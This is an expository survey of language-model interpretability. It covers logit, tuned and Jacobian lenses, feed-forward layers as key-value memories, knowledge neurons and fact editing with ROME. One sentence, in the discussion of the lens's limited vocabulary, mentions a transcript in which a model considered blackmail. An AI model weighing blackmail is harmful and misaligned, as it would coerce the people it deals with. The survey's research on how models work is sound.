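Later in 2020, Wallat, Singh and Anand presented the paper BERTnesia at the BlackboxNLP workshop. They had every layer of BERT complete factual statements, using a masked-word head at each, and found that the intermediate layers contributed between 17 and 60 per cent of all the knowledge they could recover. Their work is close to the logit lens in method and purpose, though they counted correct facts rather than following a single prediction through the network.

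There were at least two ways to read a middle layer as words, and nostalgebraist's stood out for its simplicity. It required no training, labelled data or list of facts to test, only a matrix that every language model already has.

### Crediting single heads and layers

Elhage and colleagues, who acknowledged nostalgebraist's post, took the idea from whole layers to single components. Since the final vector is a sum, one can apply the unembedding to each term separately. If $c$ is the vector that a head or feed-forward layer adds, $s$ the factor by which the final normalisation divides, and $u_t$ the row of $W_U$ for token $t$, then the component contributes

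$$\Delta_t(c) = \frac{u_t \cdot c}{s}$$

to that token's logit. Circuits researchers call this direct logit attribution. They usually apply it to the gap between two tokens, because adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing.

In the table's example, the difference between the rows for "are" and "is" is (0, 2). The later head contributes $2 \times 8 / 7$, or about 2.3, to the gap in favour of "are", and everything before it contributes about −0.3, for a final gap of 2. Apart from the rescaling, the logit lens at layer $\ell$ is the sum of these contributions up to that layer.

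Direct attribution exactly measures a component's direct contribution to the output, but it leaves out the component's effects through later components. GPT-2's S-inhibition heads, for example, work by changing the queries of the name-mover heads. A large direct contribution can also overstate how much the output depends on a component, because other heads may take over when a researcher removes it, as they did for the name-mover heads.

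In *Query Lens*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026) try to capture what is missing when each feature (a direction in the model's vectors) is interpreted only by the tokens it promotes directly. They also consider its effects through later parts of the model.

### Reading the weights themselves

One can also project weights into the vocabulary without running the model on any text. Dar and colleagues did this systematically in 2022, in an NLP paper called *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*. For a vector of output weights, the result is a list of tokens, which is how researchers read single memory values in feed-forward layers. For an attention head, the result is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

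$$W_U\, W_O W_V\, W_E$$

Each entry in a head's table is how much attending to one token would raise the logit of another. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so each table has about 2.5 billion entries, and researchers look only at the largest.

Elhage and colleagues had computed the same product a year earlier, but for one-layer models, where a head takes token embeddings directly as input and its output goes straight to the unembedding. Dar and colleagues applied it to heads deep inside ordinary transformers. That extension makes sense only if the layers in between use roughly the same coordinates as the embedding and unembedding.

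The projection makes it possible to compare separately trained models. The coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary, so two models may represent the same thing by different vectors. If one rotates all of a model's vectors by a matrix $R$, a weight vector $w$ becomes $Rw$ and the unembedding becomes $W_U R^\top$, but the scores stay the same:

$$(W_U R^\top)(R w) = W_U w$$

Dar and colleagues used this method to match parameters between models that shared a vocabulary. They also built a working classifier by translating the weights of a fine-tuned model into the coordinates of another model that had only been pretrained. Belrose and colleagues describe this work as an application of the logit lens, so it was not an independent discovery of the method.

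*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides newer evidence for shared coordinates. Shone and Dunlap moved the outputs of single neurons to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network.

### Failures of the logit lens, and the tuned lens

The logit lens works much worse on some models than on GPT-2. In 2021, nostalgebraist found that it extracted little from GPT-Neo, a family of open models with a similar design. Keeping the model's last layer in place before the unembedding helped only partly. Belrose and colleagues still got no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, two other open decoders, the top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. The disappearance of the input, which had surprised nostalgebraist, therefore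 does not happen in all decoders.

Even where the lists look sensible, the lens can systematically favour some tokens over others. Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large sample of text, once for the lens and once for the model's final output, and measured how far the two averages diverged. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by only 0.0068 bits. Part of the change from layer to layer is the same for every text, so one can't read the whole change as the model revising its prediction in light of new information.

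Belrose and colleagues suggested two causes. The updates of the later layers may not average to zero, and the model can then come to depend on a constant that the lens leaves out. The layers also do not share coordinates perfectly. A few coordinates have very large values in only some layers, and even without these, the statistics of the vectors differ more the farther apart the layers are.

The tuned lens corrects for both with a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

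$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(x) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell x + b_\ell)$$

Belrose and colleagues keep the model frozen and train only $A_\ell$ and the bias, to bring the lens's distribution as close as possible to the model's final one. $A_\ell$ starts as the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. For the smallest GPT-2, $A_\ell$ has about 590,000 entries, whereas a new unembedding matrix would have almost 39 million per layer.

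The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own output, whether right or wrong. Its training objective therefore doesn't reward being more accurate than the model, whereas an ordinary probe trained on correct labels may learn information that the model lacks.

In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had lower perplexity and much less bias than the logit lens at every layer. It also produced readable predictions for GPT-Neo in layers where the logit lens had failed. A map trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with little loss, which suggests that coordinates drift gradually across layers. Maps trained on Meta's LLaMA 13B also transferred well to Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B.

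Low perplexity shows that the lens predicts the model's output well, but the lens might use features that the model doesn't. To test this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the residual stream whose removal changed the tuned lens's output the most. Removing the same directions from the model's own vectors tended to change the model's output disproportionately as well. This is good evidence that the lens and the model rely on similar features, but it doesn't show that the lens reveals the steps by which the model reaches its answer.

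### The Jacobian lens

To name the colour of the planet fourth from the Sun, a model has to work out that the planet is Mars and then retrieve "red". Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic compared several lenses on this prompt in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). They ran most of their tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tuned lens had "red" as its top token at every layer from 38 per cent of the network's depth onward. It is trained to match the final output, so it tends to skip the intermediate step. The logit lens gave "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, but only fragments such as "vah" below 58 per cent.

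Their own method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, starts from a nudge. If one changes the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ very slightly, the final vectors at $t$ and every later position $t'$ change too. A Jacobian is the matrix that describes this response to a small change. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial x^{(L)}_{t'}}{\partial x^{(\ell)}_{t}}\right]$$

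They then put this matrix where the tuned lens has its trained one:

$$\mathrm{JLens}_\ell(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\, x)\big)$$

A token scores highly if the vector would, on average, make the model more likely to produce it now or later in the text. Averaging across prompts removes effects specific to a single prompt. For example, the vector for "spider" may lead to "8" in one prompt, but its most consistent effect across many prompts is to make the word "spider" more likely.

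A simplified network shows how this extends the logit lens. Suppose that each later layer adds a fixed linear function $M_k x$ of the stream at the same position. Then

$$J_\ell = (I + M_L)(I + M_{L-1}) \cdots (I + M_{\ell+1})$$

The logit lens replaces this product with the identity matrix $I$. The resulting error is small near the last layer, where the product has few factors, and grows towards the early layers.

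In such a network, the tuned lens could learn the same matrix. The tuned lens and the Jacobian differ when features are correlated in the data. Suppose two features always occur together but later layers use only one of them. The tuned lens is trained to predict the output, so it can rely on either feature, because the data never separate them. The Jacobian attributes the later layers' response only to the feature they use and passes the other on unchanged.

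### Tests of the Jacobian lens

To compare lenses more systematically, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts. In each prompt, the model has to work out a known concept that appears in neither the text nor the predicted output, such as a planned rhyme, the correct spelling of a misspelled word or an intermediate result in arithmetic. They counted how often the concept was among a lens's top k tokens at any layer, for different values of k.

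The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions and on passages that evoke an unnamed concept, and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens did worse than both, and recovered almost nothing on two sets, where the next token was a full stop or a line break. But the tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token, and the J-lens was worst through most of the network.

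Gurnee and colleagues found that in early layers, the tuned lens's advantage in prediction over the logit lens came mostly from the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input. The tuned lens's matrix was practically the identity in those layers, and removing the constant made its output almost the same as the logit lens's. The constant probably helps mainly by favouring common tokens. They measured this on their own model, so it may not hold for all the models in the 2023 paper, but it is a reason not to take lower perplexity in early layers as a sign of better insight.

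They also tested whether the model uses the directions that the lens finds. Each token has a lens vector, which is its row of $W_U J_\ell$. To exchange two concepts, one puts their lens vectors side by side in a matrix $V$, works out how much of each the residual stream contains, and swaps the two amounts:

$$x \leftarrow x + V\big(\pi(c) - c\big), \qquad c = V^{+}x$$

where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$ and $\pi$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. Everything else in the stream stays as it was.

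Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". Swapping "spider" for "ant" along their J-lens directions changes the answer to "6", though neither word is in the prompt. Over 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer that fits the new concept in 70 per cent of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and with Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent with the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions succeeded substantially less often. On two-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the hidden concept also changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction.

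Swapping the concepts took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model works out the animal first and then uses it. If the vector for "spider" already contained some of the answer "8", so that the concept swap simply inserted a new answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

### Early layers, small models and the J++ lens

In roughly the first third of the network, the J-lens mostly produces noise. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether these layers contain nothing readable as words or whether the method fails there. *R-lens* (2026), a post on the Alignment Forum, gives evidence that the method is at least partly responsible. The Jacobian for an early layer is calculated backward through many nonlinear steps, and errors can build up. The R-lens changes some rules of this calculation, for instance by treating the factor by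 which normalisation divides as a constant.

In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens ranked "Japan" highly at the word "sushi" from layer 2, while the J-lens did so only from layer 14. In nearly all the models tested, removing the R-lens direction for the hidden concept lowered accuracy much more than removing the J-lens direction, even when the removal covered only the first half of the layers. The early readings are therefore unlikely to be meaningless. But the R-lens had no advantage in the smallest models, and its lead grew with model size.

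The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) announced in the October edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, deals with another source of noise. The J-lens gives every token position equal weight, but the Jacobians from some positions are so noisy that they spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey sort the vectors at each layer into clusters and compute a separate matrix $J_{\ell,m}$ for each cluster $m$. They combine these with learned weights $w_{\ell,m}$:

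$$J^{++}_\ell = \sum_m w_{\ell,m}\, J_{\ell,m}$$

In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters with poor readouts. The J++ lens also uses the R-lens's backward calculation and filters out tokens that turn up for no apparent reason. Because the result is still one matrix per layer, applying it takes no more compute than applying the J-lens.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it recovers hidden concepts more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens, but they give no figures in their short announcement and ask readers to treat it like preliminary results from a lab meeting. The gain also needs to show up in interventions, because a method that learns to discard poor readouts will produce cleaner lists whether or not the remaining tokens play any part in the computation.

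Even the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens is in doubt on small models. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* (2026) reports that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the smallest GPT-2. It ranked the correct answer 11,184th at the first of these layers and still only 405th at the ninth. The author first fitted the lens on 30 sequences, but using 150 made little difference, and Gurnee and colleagues had found that 10 were enough to beat both older lenses on Sonnet 4.5.

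This failure is partly expected because the J-lens is poor at predicting the next token, but it also lost on a second test that the author thinks it should have won. By contrast, Anthropic's *External commentary* on the original paper includes an independent replication of some of the paper's findings on a larger open model. The simplest explanation is that the J-lens helps more in large models, which would fit the R-lens results, but Gurnee and colleagues say they do not know how the structure they found depends on model size.

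### Information a lens can read but the model does not use

The usual objection to probes, that the model may not use what they decode, also applies to lenses. In *the logit lens zoo*, a survey of the many variants, mischief (2026) allows for this by loosely defining a lens as something whose output is "maybe causally relevant".

The objection applies to some lenses more than others. The logit lens has no trained parts, so it can't learn a task as a probe can. But using it assumes that a direction means the same thing in the middle of the network as at the end, and later layers may erase or overwrite the information it decodes. The tuned lens is a restricted kind of trained probe, and it may decode the answer from features that are only correlated with it. The J-lens measures causal effects, but only those of very small changes, averaged over many texts. The tokens it lists for a particular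 prompt therefore show the effect the vector tends to have in other texts, which may differ from its effect in that prompt.

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 several tasks on Spanish passages that never named the language, and swapped the lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French". When asked for the language, the model now answered "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. "Spanish" was among the lens's top tokens in all these tasks, and over eight passages it appeared about equally often in each, so the list of top tokens could not show which tasks depended on it.

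For two-step questions, there is stronger evidence that the lens-readable part of a concept's direction is the part that affects the answer. Gurnee and colleagues found a direction for each hidden concept without the J-lens, by averaging the model's vectors over prompts that imply the concept in different ways. They then split this direction into a combination of at most 25 lens vectors and a remainder. The combination accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. When they also prevented the swapped remainder from altering the lens-readable part in later layers, its success rate fell to 6 per cent.

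*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic invited, agrees that the method finds something significant inside models, but warns that it is easy to read too much into explanations made after the fact. The lens also has a limited vocabulary, with one vector per token, so a concept whose name takes several tokens shows up only in pieces. In a transcript where a model considered blackmail, the list contained "black" and "ext". A longer name, or a concept without one, may not show up at all.

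The model can also use information that is missing from the list. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it has to track how many characters it has written, and it breaks the lines in about the right place. No numbers appeared in the J-lens's lists during this task, and swapping the lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at 20 positions in the text, and the same swap changed the model's answer from 46 to 65.

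## Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, but early research on transformers concentrated on attention. In 2020, NLP researchers proposed that each neuron in these layers works like an entry in a memory. Its input weights determine which texts activate it, and its output weights raise the scores of certain tokens. Circuits researchers wrote down nearly the same analysis a year later but made little progress with it. There is fairly good evidence that many neurons fit this description. There is much less evidence for a later, stronger claim that a model stores each fact in a few particular neurons or one particular layer.

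### From two matrices to a list of memories

If one leaves out the constants and writes vectors as rows, a feed-forward layer computes

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)\,V = \sum_{i=1}^{d_m} f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here $d_m$ is the number of neurons and $f$ is the nonlinearity. Each neuron $i$ has a memory key $k_i$ (its input weights, a row of $K$) and a memory value $v_i$ (its output weights, a row of $V$). The layer compares the residual-stream vector $x$ with every key, then adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match better.

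In 2015, Sukhbaatar, Weston and Fergus had built an explicit memory into a neural network with almost the same formula:

$$\mathrm{MN}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d_m} p_i\, v_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp(x \cdot k_i)}{\sum_m \exp(x \cdot k_m)}$$

A feed-forward layer differs from a key-value memory only in lacking the softmax, which makes the memory's weights add up to one, as in attention. Without that constraint, the layer's output can be zero when no key matches, so it does not need anything like an attention sink.

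Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, used this similarity to simplify the transformer. They removed the feed-forward layers and gave each attention head a set of learned keys and values that stay the same for every text. Each head attended to these and to the tokens together, using a single softmax. On standard language-modelling tests, the simplified models performed about as well as ordinary transformers. Learned memories can therefore replace feed-forward layers, but the experiment does not show what an ordinary feed-forward layer stores.

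A layer with two neurons and a residual stream with two coordinates is enough to show how memories affect the next word. Suppose the text so far is "She lived abroad for a", and the stream at "a" is (3, 1). Neuron 1 has the key (1, −1) and responds to passages about lengths of time. Neuron 2 has the key (1, 0) and responds to texts that end in "for a". The matches are 2 and 3. If the memory values are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the layer adds (2, 3) to the stream. Multiplying by the unembedding gives the change in each token's logit, ignoring normalisation and later layers:

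| | "week", row (2, 0) | "fee", row (0, 2) | "while", row (1.5, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 adds 2 × (1, 0) | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Neuron 2 adds 3 × (0, 1) | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |
| The layer adds (2, 3) | 4 | 6 | 7.5 |

The top word is "week" for neuron 1 and "fee" for neuron 2, but "while" for their combined output. With another text, where the stream is (−1, 2), the matches are −3 and −1. A layer whose nonlinearity replaces negative numbers with zero then adds nothing, whereas a softmax memory would still give neuron 2 a weight of 0.88.

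### Which texts activate a memory key

The formula holds for any feed-forward layer, even one with random weights, so whether "memory" is a good description depends on what training has put into the keys and values. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, examined the keys and values of a 16-layer decoder model with 247 million parameters, trained on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia.

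Geva and colleagues randomly picked ten of the 4,096 neurons in each layer of this model. They took every beginning of every sentence in the training data, from the first word alone to the whole sentence, and for each neuron kept the 25 beginnings that activated it most. Graduate students in NLP then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They called a pattern shallow if it was a string of words and semantic if it was a topic or meaning.

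The students found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. The patterns covered between 65 and 80 per cent of the texts. A neuron in layer 1 responded to texts ending in "substitutes", one in layer 6 to military texts ending in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 to descriptions of television programmes. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones were more common from layer 10 up. A test on 1,600 keys that needed no human judgement supported this. Removing the last word of a text affected the activation more than removing the first, but the last word mattered less in the upper layers.

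Only one person annotated each key, and Geva and colleagues did not repeat the annotation with random directions in place of trained keys. A random direction might also pick out texts with something in common, especially in early layers, where texts with the same last word have similar vectors. The 25 texts that activate a neuron most strongly, out of a whole training set, are also weak evidence of what it does at ordinary levels of activation.

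### Which tokens a memory value favours

Geva and colleagues multiplied each memory value by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token, as the logit lens does with the whole residual stream. A neuron's activation scales all these scores equally, so the ranking of tokens is the same for every text that activates the neuron. If a memory links a pattern to whatever usually follows it, the value's top token should often be the next word after the text that most activates the key.

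The match rate was near zero in layers 1 to 10, then rose quickly from layer 11 to reach 3.5 per cent. A token drawn at random from the vocabulary would match only 0.0004 per cent of the time, but that is a weak baseline. A few common words make up much of any English text, so always guessing "the" might do about as well as the memories.

The 100 values that gave the most probability to a single token provide better evidence. Of these, 97 were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, the top token was the next word in at least one of the key's 50 strongest texts. One value favoured "part", which was the next word in 92 per cent of its key's texts, including one that continued "owing in large part". Another favoured "jail", which was the next word in only 4 per cent of its key's texts. A minority of memories in the upper layers therefore link a pattern directly to the next word. The lower layers'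 results are inconclusive, because projecting vectors into the vocabulary is less reliable far from the output.

### How the memories combine

On 4,000 new texts, between 10 and 50 per cent of the neurons in a layer were active at once. In every layer, the output's top-ranked token differed from the top-ranked token of every single memory for at least 68 per cent of texts, as in the two-neuron example. The exceptions were often easy predictions, and in 60 per cent of them the next token was a common word such as "the" or "of". Geva and colleagues suggested that single memories may be enough for very common patterns.

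Geva and colleagues also compared each layer's output with what was already in the residual stream. For about a third of the texts, the stream's top token matched the model's final answer within the bottom few layers, and the share grew quickly from layer 10. Most feed-forward layers left the top token unchanged. When it did change, the new one was rarely the feed-forward layer's own top token. More often it was a compromise that neither the stream nor the layer had ranked first. They guessed that feed-forward layers might work by suppressing the leading candidate so that another could take its place.

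### Memory values that promote concepts

Two years later, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) tested this guess and added the missing comparison with random vectors.

Annotators examined the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each of ten memory values per layer, in both the Wikipedia model and the smallest GPT-2, and looked for patterns shared by at least four tokens. The high-scoring tokens for one GPT-2 value included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". Those for another included "which", "whose", "whom" and "where".

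| Vectors | Top tokens that fit a concept, Wikipedia model (%) | The same in GPT-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory values | 55.1 | 36.7 |
| Random vectors | 22.7 | 16 |
| Whole output of a layer | 19.7 | 11.8 |

The figures for memory values and whole outputs exclude patterns made up only of very common words and punctuation. Annotators found patterns in random vectors surprisingly often, so a few sensible-looking tokens are not proof of a concept. The gap between memory values and random vectors was wider for patterns of meaning. In GPT-2, these covered 24.9 per cent of the tokens for memory values and 4 per cent for random vectors. The low figures for whole outputs are a reason to study memories one at a time, since adding hundreds of them together blurs the concepts.

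These concepts appeared in every layer, unlike the matches with the next word. The two results are compatible because a value can favour words for food and drink without its top token being the next word of any particular text. But in both models, a large share of the top tokens fitted no concept. Geva and colleagues think the true share that fits a concept is higher than they measured, because annotators had to recognise rare words and word fragments without context.

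The results did not support the veto idea as a general account. In a 24-layer GPT-2, the researchers took the ten memories that contributed most to a layer's output and measured what they added to a token's logit. When a token had just become the model's final choice, these memories added 1.3 on average, and the most favourable added 8.5. When a token had just lost first place, the average was 0.1. Tokens therefore mostly lost first place because others overtook them. The pattern was weaker in the Wikipedia model, where both averages were close to zero. In the last few layers of both models, some memories sharply lowered the leading token's logit.

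If the token lists describe what memory values do, raising a neuron's activation should make the model produce more of the words on its list. Geva and colleagues took less than five minutes to choose ten GPT-2 values that favoured words such as "safe" and "thank", then fixed their activations at a high level. On prompts that tend to provoke abuse, toxic completions fell from 58.5 to 30.8 per cent, while blocking a list of banned words only reduced them to 46.9 per cent. Using ten values chosen by an automatic toxicity grader only reduced them to 52.7 per cent, so the choice of concept mattered. Fixing the hand-picked values also made GPT-2 worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity from 21.7 to 25.3. This is causal evidence that memory values have the effects their token lists suggest, but it does not show that GPT-2 normally uses these ten to avoid abuse.

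### The circuits version

In an appendix, Elhage and colleagues derived a very similar analysis for a transformer with one attention layer and one feed-forward layer. The inputs to the neurons at position $i$, before the nonlinearity, are

$$z_i = W_1 e_{t_i} + \sum_h \sum_j a^h_{ij}\, W_1 W^h_{OV}\, e_{t_j}$$

The product $W_1 e_t$ shows how much token $t$ excites each neuron when it is the current token, and $W_1 W^h_{OV} e_t$ shows the same for a token that head $h$ attends to. The product $W_U W_2$ gives each neuron's effect on every logit. Each of its columns is the list of token scores that Geva, Schuster and colleagues had computed for a memory value a year earlier.

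The approaches differ mainly in how they identify what activates a neuron. Elhage and colleagues proposed reading this from the neuron's weights, while the NLP researchers collected texts that activated it. Reading the weights becomes difficult in deeper networks, where a neuron's input includes the output of earlier feed-forward layers.

Elhage and colleagues had a method but few results. They reported "much less success" with feed-forward layers and called this a major weakness of their work. They found it hard even to form hypotheses about most neurons. The exceptions were about 5 per cent of the way through the model and often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings, which fits the shallow patterns in the lowest layers of the Wikipedia model. In a February 2023 update, Chris Olah still described these layers as the article's biggest weakness and cited new evidence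 that typical neurons are polysemantic.

They also noticed neurons whose output weights point in nearly the opposite direction to their input weights. These neurons may delete information from the residual stream to make room for more. They fit the formula for a key-value memory, but deleting information is not much like recalling it.

The NLP researchers probably got further partly because they set a lower standard for success. They asked whether a key's texts shared recognisable patterns, and they counted a key with three or four patterns as a positive result. The circuits researchers would have seen the same key as a failure, because they wanted neurons with a single clear meaning from which they could build a full account of the computation. The NLP researchers also did not need to explain how a layer's input was produced, so the nonlinearities that blocked the circuits approach did not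 stop them. And their field already had large collections of factual statements for testing language models, which gave them an obvious next question.

### Knowledge neurons

That question was whether single memories hold single facts. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for them in the smaller BERT, using 27,738 facts with several wordings each, such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a masked word. Let $P(w)$ be the probability of the right answer when the researchers set one neuron's activation to $w$, and let $\bar w$ be its normal value. They scored the neuron by

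$$\mathrm{Attr} = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha = P(\bar w) - P(0)$$

The second equality follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, so the score equals the fall in the answer's probability when the neuron is set to zero. Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored highly for most wordings of a fact, about four per fact. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, while facts of different kinds shared almost none.

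Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. The drop was partly guaranteed, since the score selects neurons for this effect. Web texts not used in the selection provide better evidence. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on texts that mentioned both parts of a fact, with the answer masked, and 0.019 on texts that mentioned only its subject. The neurons for Dublin responded strongly to a sentence calling it Ireland's capital but weakly to one praising it as a destination.

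Dai and colleagues then tried to change facts by rewriting the memory values directly. To replace the answer $t$ with $t'$, they subtracted the embedding of the old word from each value and added eight times the embedding of the new one:

$$v_i \leftarrow v_i - e_t + 8\,e_{t'}$$

After the edit, BERT gave the new answer for 34.4 per cent of the facts, compared with none after edits to random neurons. That is a large effect for changing about four of 36,864 neurons, but the edit still failed in most cases.

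### Rewriting a whole layer

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts in decoder models, and in whole layers rather than single neurons. Their version of activation patching, causal tracing, has three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save all its internal vectors.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely.
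3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore some of the saved vectors, and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer in GPT-2 XL by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

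Dai and colleagues found BERT's knowledge neurons mostly in its top layers, but they examined only the position of the masked answer. The strongest middle-layer effects in GPT-2 were at the subject, so the two studies, which seem to contradict each other, may have found different stages of one process.

To test their conclusion, Meng and colleagues developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats a layer's entire output matrix as one memory. The key $k_*$ is the pattern of activation across all the layer's neurons at the end of the subject's name. The value $v_*$ is an output vector, found by gradient descent, that makes the model give the new answer. The edit to the output matrix $W$ is

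$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where $C$ records how neuron activations vary together in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other activation pattern $k$, the output changes in proportion to $k_*^\top C^{-1} k$, which is small if the two patterns have little in common.

In a test with 10,000 statements, GPT-2 XL gave the intended answer for 22.2 per cent before editing and 99.8 per cent after editing with ROME. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6 per cent, so this figure alone is not evidence for a memory. Stronger evidence comes from a harder set of false statements, on which ROME's edits carried over to paraphrases without spreading to other subjects. The other methods each achieved only one of these results.

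However, ROME's kind of memory is not specific to feed-forward layers. ROME builds on an observation from the 1970s that any matrix can serve as an associative memory. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied the same update to several matrices in Mamba, a non-transformer language model.

### Editing success and location

A successful edit shows that a layer can hold a new fact, but not that the old fact was stored there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing predicts where edits work best. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter decoder, and then edited each fact at several layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers with the strongest tracing effects.

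Tracing effects did not predict editing success. At layer 6, where researchers usually apply ROME in this model, the correlation between the two was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent. ROME achieved more than 96 per cent of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last, even though tracing located many facts well outside the layers researchers usually edit.

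Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the right answer from a noisy prompt like the ones used in tracing. Tracing never explained more than a further 3.2 per cent of the variation. They conclude that tracing shows where information about the answer is present as the model runs, which need not be the best place to change it. They do not conclude that tracing is wrong. To explain the result, they suggest that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any middle layer could store a given fact equally well.

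Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, questioned whether the neurons hold facts at all. They applied Dai and colleagues' method to grammar and found one BERT neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". Setting the plural neuron to zero also made "two", "both" and "several" less likely, but it had the same effect on "scattered", which tends to occur with plural nouns but is not itself plural. The neuron therefore seems to reflect which words occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

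Suppressing these neurons changed BERT's choice between "that" and "those" before a noun in at most 5.2 per cent of test cases. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite Yao and colleagues (2023), who found that edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66 and 47.86 per cent of the time, depending on the model and data.

ROME changed answers far more reliably, but its edits were narrow. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", not knowledge.

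A key-value memory should fail in this way, because it works only from key to value, and a question that starts from "Ottawa" or "tooth pain" produces a different key. These failures therefore count against the idea that a fact has one entry which the model uses whenever the fact is relevant, but not against the idea that feed-forward layers work as memories. Attention also has to carry the recalled information to the position where the model predicts the answer, so even a perfect list of memories would explain only part of factual recall.

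### Gated layers and sparse autoencoders

Many current models, including the Llama family, use gated feed-forward layers, in which each neuron has two sets of input weights, $k_i$ and $g_i$:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i (x \cdot g_i)\,\mathrm{Swish}(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Swish is a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. The layer's output is still a weighted sum of memory values, so the analysis of values still applies. Interpreting the key is harder, because the activation now depends on two matches and can have either sign. If $x \cdot k_i$ is 3 and $x \cdot g_i$ is −2, the neuron's activation is about −5.7. The neuron then subtracts a multiple of its memory value, which makes the tokens on its list less likely.

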